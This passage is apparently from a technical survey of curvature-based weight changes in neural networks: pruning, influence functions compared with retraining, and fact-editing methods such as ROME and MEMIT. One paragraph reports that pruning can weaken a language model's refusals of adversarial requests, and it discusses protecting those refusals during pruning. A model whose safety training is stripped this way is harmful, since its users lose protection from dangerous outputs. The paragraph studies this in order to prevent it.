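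SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies this objective to large language models. *Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025) describes the procedure. Each row of W produces one output, and every row has the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. This matrix has one row and one column per input, so it is far smaller than the layer's full curvature block. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right, deletes the weights whose removal would add the least error according to the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula, and adjusts only the weights further to the right. After pruning one block of layers, it runs the calibration text through the pruned block and uses the outputs to compute the next block's curvature.

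The quadratic is exact only for the error in the layer's own output. Up to a constant, XXᵀ is the input matrix A from K-FAC, and SparseGPT in effect replaces the matrix of output gradients, S, with the identity, so it treats output changes of equal size as equally harmful. If one output has no effect on later layers and another is multiplied by ten, equal errors in the two will have very different effects on the model's answer, but SparseGPT will penalize them equally.

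Dong and colleagues proved that, in a fully connected ReLU network, the error in the final output is at most the sum of the layer errors, each multiplied by the norms (sizes) of all later weight matrices. With ten later layers of norm 2, that factor is 1,024. They argue that the output grows by a similar factor, so the relative error should stay manageable, but this is an estimate and not part of the proof. The layer-wise formula can therefore be exact for each layer and still be a poor guide to how much the whole model will change.

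### How much compensation recovers in a large language model

Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, tested compensation separately from the choice of what to delete. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a number called a singular value, and a model can be compressed by deleting some of these values instead of individual weights. They used an existing method, SVD-LLM, to pick the values to delete, then adjusted the remaining values with the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula. They measured the curvature of the model's actual loss, not of each layer's output.

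The table gives their results for OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The original model has a perplexity of 10.86.

| Share of parameters removed | Perplexity with SVD-LLM alone | Perplexity after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.05 | 12.00 |
| 40% | 15.27 | 14.25 |
| 60% | 53.23 | 23.76 |
| 80% | 6,777.57 | 316.47 |

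At 60 percent, compensation removes about half of the added loss. At 80 percent it still helps a lot, but a model with a perplexity of 316 is useless. The matrices change more than these percentages suggest, because storing half as many numbers this way means keeping only a quarter of a square matrix's singular values.

Using curvature to choose which weights to delete helped little, lowering perplexity from 23.76 to 23.39 at 60 percent sparsity. Most of the benefit came from adjusting the remaining weights, which is the part of pruning most like an edit. Safari and Hutter also multiplied the computed adjustment by a tuned factor because their curvature estimate was approximate. They therefore took the direction of the step from the formula but tuned its length.

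### What recomputing the curvature gains

If long steps cause the trouble, one remedy is to take several short ones and measure the curvature again after each. The two-weight example shows that this helps even when the loss is exactly quadratic. Deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.75 and moves the second weight from 1 to 1.5. With the first weight fixed at zero, deleting the second raises the loss by another ½ × 2 × 1.5² = 2.25. The total is 3.0, which is the true increase from deleting both. In a real network, remeasuring also accounts for changes in the curvature.

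In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020), Laurent, Ballas and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation on three small image classifiers. They removed between 95 and 99 percent of the weights in up to 140 rounds, with no retraining between rounds. Using more rounds sharply reduced the change in loss. When they used Optimal Brain Damage to remove all of these weights in one round, with no penalty on large steps, the loss diverged in all five runs.

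After the first round of pruning, a network is no longer at a minimum, so Laurent and colleagues put the slope back into the formula. In an 18-layer network pruned over 140 rounds, the loss changed by 1.95 under the original rule and by 1.22 with the slope included. A rule that used the slope alone gave 1.36, which differs from 1.22 by no more than the variation between runs. In these experiments, short steps and an up-to-date slope mattered more than second derivatives. However, the result applies only to diagonal curvature, which Singh and Alistarh found to be a poor estimate. Even under the best rule, the 18-layer network's error rate before retraining was about 21 percentage points above the original 5 percent.

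Singh and Alistarh found a similar benefit with their fuller matrix. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights, recomputing the curvature during pruning improved accuracy without retraining.

The evidence for language models is less clear. In *The Iterative Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Wu, Modoranu and colleagues (2024) ran SparseGPT repeatedly, with fresh data in each round. They first removed half the weights from three image classifiers. Accuracy for the smallest, with 5 million weights, fell from 72.1 percent to 63.0 percent after one round and was 64.1 percent after 75. The largest, with 86 million weights, lost only 1.6 points in the first round and regained less than 0.2 in the later ones. They also ran three rounds on two language models, the larger with over a billion weights. Perplexity on general web text was about one point lower than after a single round.

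Each of these rounds also included an ordinary training step, so the gains do not come from recomputing alone. Running more than three rounds improved the language models on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but made them worse on web text. Wu and colleagues call this overfitting. More rounds can correct an outdated curvature estimate, but they can also fit the model too closely to a small sample of text.

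Many published pruning results include retraining, which makes them weaker evidence about the quadratic approximation than their accuracy suggests. Laurent and colleagues found that the loss right after pruning barely predicted how well their two larger networks did after retraining, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.20. The advantage of the curvature-based rule disappeared after one pass through the training data. Singh and Alistarh found that a small advantage remained after gradual pruning and retraining. ResNet-50 with 80 percent of its weights removed reached 76.8 percent accuracy with WoodFisher and 76.6 percent with magnitude pruning. With 98 percent removed, the figures were 65.6 and 64.3 percent. The one-step results are the better guide for editing, because an editor usually wants to use the model straight away.

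### What average loss hides

The formulas predict the change in average loss, which doesn't always match the change in behavior. Le Cun and colleagues used their estimates of how much each deletion would raise the loss to find an entire layer that they could remove from an earlier digit network. Loss rose tenfold on the training set and by half on new digits, but the network misclassified fewer new digits. The average loss can also change little when the network gets worse on a small share of inputs.

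Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, found this kind of damage in BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models. Researchers usually calibrate SparseGPT and similar methods on English text alone. Zeng and colleagues removed half the weights from versions of BLOOM with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters and measured perplexity in 20 languages. After English-only calibration, perplexity rose most in the languages with the least training data. It rose less in languages that resembled the calibration language.

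To fix this, they changed the calibration data but not the pruning formula. They still used 256 passages, but divided them among the languages in proportion to BLOOM's training data. English got 87 passages, and ten languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili, got one each. This reduced the damage from SparseGPT and two other compression methods, especially in languages with little training data. English also improved slightly.

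The result matches the earlier example of an English retain set that leaves French unprotected. Even one Igbo passage in 256 adds only a little protection, because a curvature of 100 on Igbo text then contributes about 0.4 to the average. Zeng and colleagues add a second reason, which is that training minimizes the total loss but not the loss for each language. The slope of the Igbo loss may therefore not be zero, in which case a weight change can raise that loss in proportion to the size of the change. The curvature term leaves out this effect.

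The same reasoning suggests that pruning could damage safety training, since a model seldom has to refuse a request in ordinary text. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning rules treat safety-related weights as unimportant because safety is a tiny part of what a model learns. Pruning could then weaken refusals without making the model less fluent. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) offers some experimental support. It reports how often three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused adversarial requests after 30 percent pruning. A rule that protected the parts of the network involved in refusal kept refusal rates up to 50 percent higher than Probe Pruning did, a similar rule without this protection.

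That comparison shows that refusals depend on which weights a rule removes. It doesn't show whether using curvature would protect refusals, because it did not include SparseGPT or any other clearly second-order rule. There is little reason to expect curvature to protect them if the calibration text contains no harmful requests. The Igbo result suggests adding such requests to the calibration text, and an editor could likewise add them to a retain set.

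### Why an edit is a different test

Pruning experiments measure specificity and how large a weight change is safe. They cannot show whether a new behavior carries over to new inputs, such as a rephrased question that should get the new answer, because pruning sets weights to zero without aiming to produce a new behavior.

Even the size of a safe step does not transfer directly from pruning to editing. Deleting half of a model's weights is usually a far larger change than correcting one fact, so a model's collapse at 80 percent compression is weak evidence against small edits. But a pruning method can search through millions of weights for the ones whose deletion raises the loss least. An edit has to change whatever the target behavior depends on, and changing those weights may raise the loss more. An accurate prediction for deleting the 30 percent of weights that affect the loss least does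 not guarantee an accurate one for an edit of the same length in a direction where the loss rises faster.

Hassibi and Stork noted that their method can set a weight to any constant, not just zero. Fact editing constrains the model's output instead of a weight, which allows the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues describe.

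## Does the computed step match retraining? Evidence from influence functions

Pruning experiments test how well curvature predicts the harm from a weight change, but not whether a computed change resembles anything that training would have produced. Influence functions estimate how a model would have turned out if one training example had been missing, and researchers can check the estimate by removing the example and retraining. Second-order edits use the same formula, so the results are also evidence about editing.

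### The formula and three ways to be right

When one of n training examples, with loss ℓ, is missing, the predicted change in the weights is the one derived earlier:

δ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ.

This is a single step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation. An editor can choose how far to move in this direction, whereas an influence function fixes the distance with the factor 1/n.

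Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts that number for every input. Its training values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its loss on a value x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4, and its curvature is 1. The slope of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four values is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The prediction falls short because removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. In this model, with n training values, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the prediction, so the shortfall is small in a large dataset.

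Most researchers test the effect on a prediction instead of on the weights. If g′ is the gradient of the loss on a test example, removing a training example changes that loss by about g′·δ = (1/n)g′ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, which is called the influence score. Apart from its scale, this is the same product that determines how far an edit carries over to a new input. Accurate scores would therefore let researchers predict an edit's effect on a new question before making the edit.

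A method can agree with retraining in three ways. It can rank the training examples correctly by importance, predict the size of each example's effect, or produce weights that work when loaded into the model. In the five-number example, the formula ranks all five removals correctly but underestimates each effect by 20 percent. When the 10 is removed, the formula gives a weight of 2.8, while retraining gives 2.5.

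Published tests report correlations, so they mostly measure whether the predicted ranking is right. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual values follow a straight line. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Neither changes if every prediction is ten times too large, so a high correlation doesn't show that the predictions are the right size.

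### Close agreement in a model with one minimum

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the formula from classical statistics to modern machine learning. They trained a logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with a convex loss, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they found the 500 training images with the largest scores and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely, in size as well as order. They reported similar agreement for a small convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters across the whole image.

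Koh and Liang also showed why the curvature matters, using a model that tells 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, comparing gradients alone makes every training 7 appear to help the model recognize a test 7. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful training images are 7s. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the other training examples' "resistance" to a removal. An example has more influence if its gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains.

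### Weaker agreement in deeper networks

Basu and colleagues tested the formula on a series of larger networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. After training a network, they removed training examples one at a time and continued training from the existing weights for an eighth as long.

For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the influence-function estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a small difference, so most of the error in these networks came from the influence-function formula itself.

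They then moved to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, listed roughly from shallowest to deepest. Each correlation comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest scores.

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
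|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement with retraining was generally worst for the deepest networks, but the choice of test image sometimes mattered as much as the network. In a separate experiment on the small convolutional network, which has 2,600 weights, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Agreement there was also much worse for training images with middling scores than for those with the highest scores.

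Weight decay had inconsistent effects. Removing it cut the small network's correlation on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.35. On CIFAR-10, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 all had higher correlations without it, with ResNet18's rising from 0.42 to 0.69. Basu and colleagues say the reasons for such variation are hard to establish. Some of it may be chance, since a rank correlation from 40 pairs has a standard error of about 0.16.

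Their largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. Correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But when they trained the original model for two more passes through all the data, without removing anything, the loss on one of these images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

### Were the tests at fault?

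Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. The largest curvature still rose with depth and width, so large curvature alone did not make the estimates worse. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition.

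Their experiment was an easier test of the formula, though, because they computed influence from the last layer's weights alone and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer is logistic regression on fixed inputs, so the loss is convex however deep the network is. The result is good evidence against a simple link between curvature and error, but weak evidence that depth doesn't make the formula less accurate when every layer is retrained.

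Even with this simplification, the formula's predictions matched retraining poorly for their larger networks. On MNIST, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network, and it fell sharply as the number of weights grew. Epifano and colleagues suspect that the retraining caused the mismatch. When they removed an image and resumed training on MNIST, the test loss jumped around instead of settling smoothly as it had on Iris. This suggests that the network had left the area around its original minimum, which is the only area the formula describes.

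They also criticize Spearman correlation because it measures only how well the estimates rank the changes, not how well they predict the size of those changes. In one of their examples, two models both scored about 0.85, although the estimates followed the true changes in one and deviated widely in the other. They conclude that poor test scores do not prove that influence estimates are uninformative, but a flawed test cannot show that the estimates are accurate either.

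### A different target for the same formula

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* offers the most useful explanation. In that paper, Bae and colleagues split the distance between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights and continuing from the trained ones. A network with many equally good minima may reach a different one each way.
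- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because retraining then also finishes the training.
- The linearization error comes from replacing a curved path with a straight step.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse matrix only approximately.

The five-number example shows the non-convergence gap if training stops at θ = 3 instead of 4. Removing the 10 and training to the end then gives 2.5, a change of −0.5, which combines +1 from finishing the training with −1.5 from removing the example. The influence formula, applied at θ = 3, gives (3 − 10)/5 = −1.4. This is close to the −1.5 caused by the removal, so the formula estimates the removal's effect well even though it predicts the retrained weight poorly.

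Bae and colleagues measured the five parts in a range of models. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and recorded how far apart the outputs were at each stage. Some of their averages are in the table below. Numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the models have different outputs.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
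|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three parts dominate everywhere except in logistic regression, where all five vanish. Each of the three reflects a difference between retraining and the more local target introduced earlier, the proximal Bregman response function, rather than a mistake in calculating the step. This target raises the loss on one example while penalizing changes in outputs and weights. For squared error or cross-entropy, the penalty on outputs amounts to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the original labels. The current model therefore already minimizes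 both penalties, even if its training stopped early.

Influence estimates correlated much more strongly with this target than with retraining. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the Spearman correlation on MNIST was −0.08 with retraining from scratch, 0.58 with retraining from the trained weights and 0.99 with the proximal response. The improvement was smaller for LeNet, where the correlations were 0.12, 0.25 and 0.52. These correlations are better evidence than the tiny errors in the table. Removing one of several thousand examples barely changes the solution, so even a poor approximation could have a small error.

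In small fully connected networks, Bae and colleagues also separated the effect of removing an example from the effect of extra training. They continued training each network in two ways, once on all the data and once without the example, and compared the difference between the two results with the influence estimates. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation rose from −0.14 with ordinary retraining to 0.53, so the estimates had captured an effect of the removal that ordinary retraining obscured.

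They disagree with Basu and colleagues about depth, finding no strong relationship between it and any of the five parts, but agree that weight decay helps. Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, which fits theoretical work showing that very wide networks behave almost linearly in their weights.

### What the new target means for an editor

The proximal target may suit model editing better than retraining does. Someone editing a model usually wants to change one behavior, leave other outputs alone and stay near the current weights, and the proximal objective has a term for each goal. Retraining from another random start could also change many unrelated outputs.

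The editor can also minimize the proximal objective by ordinary gradient descent, as Bae and colleagues did to obtain their reference answers. This takes more compute than the one-step formula but avoids the linearization error. It also lets the editor check a computed edit directly in a small model without retraining from scratch.

The main reservation is that influence tests use a much smaller perturbation than an edit usually needs to visibly change a model's behavior. An influence test removes one example, which has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. In a small network on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

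The five-number model shows how quickly this can happen. With θ again starting at 3 and no damping, the formula predicts a change of −1.4 for one removal of the 10, and the exact proximal solution is −1.75. If the push is four times as strong, the formula predicts −5.6, but the exact solution is −28. At five times the strength, there is no exact solution, because the reward for a higher loss on the 10 grows as fast as the penalty for changing the outputs. The formula still gives −7, but there is no minimum for it to approximate.

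### Randomness between training runs

Another explanation for the mismatch is that retraining gives different results each time, because the initial weights and the order of the data vary at random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore treat the trained model as a random draw. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outcomes from training with and without it. An example might then change the average result or how much results vary between runs. Hong and colleagues cite this work as showing that randomness causes a large part of the error in single-example tests.

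Random variation between training runs could hide the effect of removing one example. Suppose that removing different examples changes a test loss by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a researcher retrains once per example, even the true effects would have an expected Pearson correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured ones. Measuring one example's effect to within a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The low correlations on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence for or against the formula.

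*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods gave inconsistent scores across random seeds, and attributes this to the shuffling of the training data. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily one could tell models trained with the example from models trained without it.

Inconsistent scores are a serious problem for someone deciding which data to remove from future training runs. They matter less to someone editing one particular model, who wants a step that suits its weights. Two models trained on the same data may need different edits, and the formula could give the correct edit for each.

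### Does a better curvature estimate help?

Improving the Hessian estimate might not help much if a different target and randomness in retraining explain most of the mismatch. Hong and colleagues tested this on the small digit networks in which they had measured the matrix errors. To reduce the randomness, they removed many examples at once and averaged over repeated runs. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets containing half the training data and trained 50 models on each. They then measured how well the influence estimates ranked the effects of the different subsets.

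Even for a change as large as leaving out half the data, influence functions can correctly rank the effects of removing different subsets while getting the sizes of those effects wrong. In a model that predicts the mean, the formula's estimate is exactly half the true effect for every subset of that size, so the ranking is perfect. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work on removing groups of examples in which rankings were good but absolute errors could be large.

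More accurate curvature gave better rankings. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton without the links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Every method, including the exact Hessian, scored lower on deeper networks.

The table breaks down the drop in score from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network. The approximation responsible for the largest share of the drop changed during training.

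| Approximation | After 10 passes | After 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using K-FAC's directions with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | −2% (a slight gain) | 30% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's own eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

After 10 passes, the switch to Gauss-Newton caused 72 percent of the lost score but only 3.5 percent of the matrix error. The size of a matrix error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the estimates. In this network, wrong eigenvalues were not the largest cause of the lost score at any of the three stages, although Hong and colleagues conclude that they account for most of both the matrix error and the lost score.

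Differences between the methods narrowed late in training. By then, most of the remaining loss came from K-FAC's eigenvalues and the missing links between layers. Of these, EK-FAC can correct only the eigenvalues. It is unclear which column best describes a large language model, since training for such models stops long before they predict their data almost perfectly. Unlike most people who compute edits, Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded directions with very small curvature.

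### Failures and partial successes in language models

Li and colleagues tested influence functions on Llama-2 and Mistral, two language models with about 7 billion weights each. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a harmful request and checked whether the training example with the highest influence was one of the harmful 20.

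When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods succeeded 82.5 to 95 percent of the time. When 8 percent was harmful, they succeeded 0.1 to 7.3 percent of the time on Llama-2 and 10 to 21.2 percent on Mistral. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples with similar internal representations, succeeded at least 96 percent of the time. On one set of arithmetic problems, the gradient methods matched test questions to training questions of the same type in 94 to 99 percent of cases, but they did badly at matching emotions and grammatical transformations.

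These tests compare influence with the researchers' expectations, not with retraining. In one case, the model's harmful answer was a numbered list of steps, and one method traced it to a harmless numbered list about recycling paper. Li and colleagues count this as an error, but the harmless list could have taught the model the numbered format, which may account for much of the loss on the harmful answer.

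They did run a partial check by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. This is better evidence of a failure, but it tests which examples make a good training set, not what happens when one of them is missing. The experiments also didn't use K-FAC or EK-FAC. The curvature-based methods often performed almost the same as a method without curvature, so the results are weak evidence about how well a good curvature estimate could work.

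Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to check which data taught a model a given behavior. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model without the sentences that contained the pattern. They studied only test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed training sentences had made a difference in these cases, so a good method should find those training sentences.

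The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version. They measured what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the grammatical pattern being tested. For the models trained on the most text, the best method reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars". It reached at most 51 percent for two other patterns and 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time.

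On all four patterns, K-FAC gave the best results of the three influence methods, and the method without curvature gave the weakest. This supports, at a much larger scale, Hong and colleagues' finding that curvature helps. However, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues, which had helped in the small digit networks. They used compressed gradients and a single training run for each setting, so the two results are hard to compare.

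Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. A low share of exact matches can therefore understate how well the method works. It also means that a behavior may depend on far more data than the sentences that directly show it.

Influence functions did worse on facts, where at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a capital and its country. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one part.

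Removing the obvious evidence for a fact did not reliably remove the fact either. One model had learned 113 facts that its training text supported. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both parts of these facts, and without many that mentioned only one. The second model failed on 52 of the facts but still answered the other 61 correctly. An edit that matched this retrained model perfectly would have left more than half of the facts in place, which complicates the use of retraining as a standard for unlearning.

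### From influence scores to edited weights

All of these language-model results concern rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescaled every gradient to the same length. This stops a few extreme examples from dominating but discards the information needed to predict the size of an effect.

An editor needs the right step length as well as the right ranking. As in pruning, a curvature estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere doesn't change the ranking. But an estimate that is ten times too small makes the computed step ten times too long, which does 100 times as much damage under the quadratic approximation. Editors can correct this by tuning the step length, as McKinney and colleagues did when they scaled each step by its effect on the outputs.

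Errors in the step's direction are harder to notice, because an influence score measures the step only along the gradient of one test example. In the three-weight example used to explain damping, the undamped edit moved one weight by almost 50 units in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. If a test example doesn't depend on that weight, its score is the same whether or not the weight moves. The score could therefore match retraining exactly even if the edited model behaves erratically on other inputs.

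An edit can also be good when the correlation is poor, because noise in retraining can ruin the correlation without affecting the edit, and a model can be useful without matching any retrained one. Bae and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared the outputs of networks with the computed weights to those of networks trained to solve the local problem. But they measured outputs on the training data, in small models, after removing one example.

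Koh and Liang's formula for replacing an example shows how far this is from correcting a fact. If the corrected version of a training example has loss ℓ_new and the old version has loss ℓ_old, the predicted change in the weights is

δ = (1/n)H⁻¹(∇ℓ_old − ∇ℓ_new).

For the town's chatbot, the old example might be a web page that gives the library's opening time as ten, and the new one the same page with "nine". Changing one page in a training set of a billion would probably leave the chatbot's answer as it was, and an accurate influence function would predict that. To make the chatbot say "nine", the editor has to step many times further in the computed direction than retraining would justify. Tests that remove a single example provide no evidence that the approximation holds for a step that long.

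## Do edited facts carry over to new wordings and consequences?

Fact editing routinely changes the weights much more than influence tests do. If a language model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", for example, an editor changes the weights until the model names a different city. The best-known methods make a second-order edit to one layer, or to a few layers in turn, although their inventors describe this as writing to a memory.

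### How ROME changes one fact

At every token, each layer of a language model adds two vectors to a running total called the hidden state. One comes from attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately with two weight matrices. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model stopped predicting the correct answer, then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought the correct prediction back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the name had a strong effect, and feed-forward blocks contributed far more to that effect than attention did.

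Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of such a block, W, as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. ROME runs the model on the name after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the inputs that reach W at the end of "Needle". This average is the key, k\*.
2. Gradient descent finds an output vector, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces W's output at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's completion of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the Needle remains a tower.
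3. ROME changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

The third step is the second-order edit. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V their corresponding values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already minimized the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Changing W by Δ then raises half this error by exactly ½tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = KKᵀ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. C is therefore the Hessian of half the error with respect to each row of W. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text, which serves as the retain set.

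Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change that the layer's output needs. ROME minimizes the cost above on the condition that Δk\* = r. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector of multipliers, so

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = r/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

For a single row, ROME's update is the basic edit H⁻¹g with H = C and g = k\*, scaled to produce the required effect. C equals K-FAC's input matrix A up to a constant factor, and ROME replaces K-FAC's output-gradient matrix S with the identity, as SparseGPT does.

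Suppose W has two inputs and one output, with C = diag(100, 1), k\* = (1, 1) and r = 1. The formula gives Δ = (0.0099, 0.990), the same edit as in the first two-weight example. The effect on any other key k is

Δk = r(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

An edit therefore affects another prompt more when that prompt's key is similar to the edited one, especially along directions that are rare in ordinary text. If another Seattle landmark has the key (1, 0), its output changes by only 0.0099. If its key is (1, 0.5), its output changes by 0.505, about half as much as the Needle's, and the model may start to place that landmark in Paris too.

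This also explains why paraphrases are a favorable test. Most repeat the subject's name, so they produce nearly the same key and receive nearly the full change. The words after the name cannot affect the key, because these models process text from left to right.

### Many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and R the changes they need. MEMIT minimizes the squared error on old and new facts together, which gives

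Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares term.

For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's edit points in the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. It produces a fraction s/(1 + s) of the required change, where s = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. With C₀ = diag(100, 1) in the example above, s is 1.01, so this fraction is 50 percent. The edit increases the loss on the old facts by 0.125, compared with 0.495 for ROME.

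MEMIT also divides the work among several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that "Needle" should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then makes a sixth of the needed change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. If the penalty grows with the square of the change, six equal changes in similar layers have a sixth of the total penalty of making the whole change in one layer, provided the layers do not interact.

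*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter form of protection, whose derivation Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, set out. The method computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ holds keys from text whose behavior should stay the same. It keeps only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero, which are directions that the stored keys hardly use. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the edit. AlphaEdit then minimizes

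‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

where V₁ holds the target values and K_p the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second protects the earlier ones, and the third is a form of damping.

In effect, AlphaEdit treats curvature as infinite in the directions that stored keys use and as zero in the rest. If it counts the second direction in the example as unused, the edit becomes (0, 1), apart from damping. AlphaEdit cannot edit a subject whose key lies entirely in used directions, because P reduces that key to zero. The guarantee covers only keys built from the directions found in the sample, so an edit can still change the output for another landmark if its key lies partly outside them.

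### What the standard scores measure

Most tests of these methods use two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE contains questions, reworded versions of them, and unrelated questions. Meng and colleagues found that the unrelated questions seldom reveal damage from an edit, because the damage is most likely to affect subjects similar to the edited one. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

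CounterFact has three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edit prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighborhood score measures how often the old answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects where it is true, such as other places in Seattle.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, with a separate edit for each of 7,500 facts.

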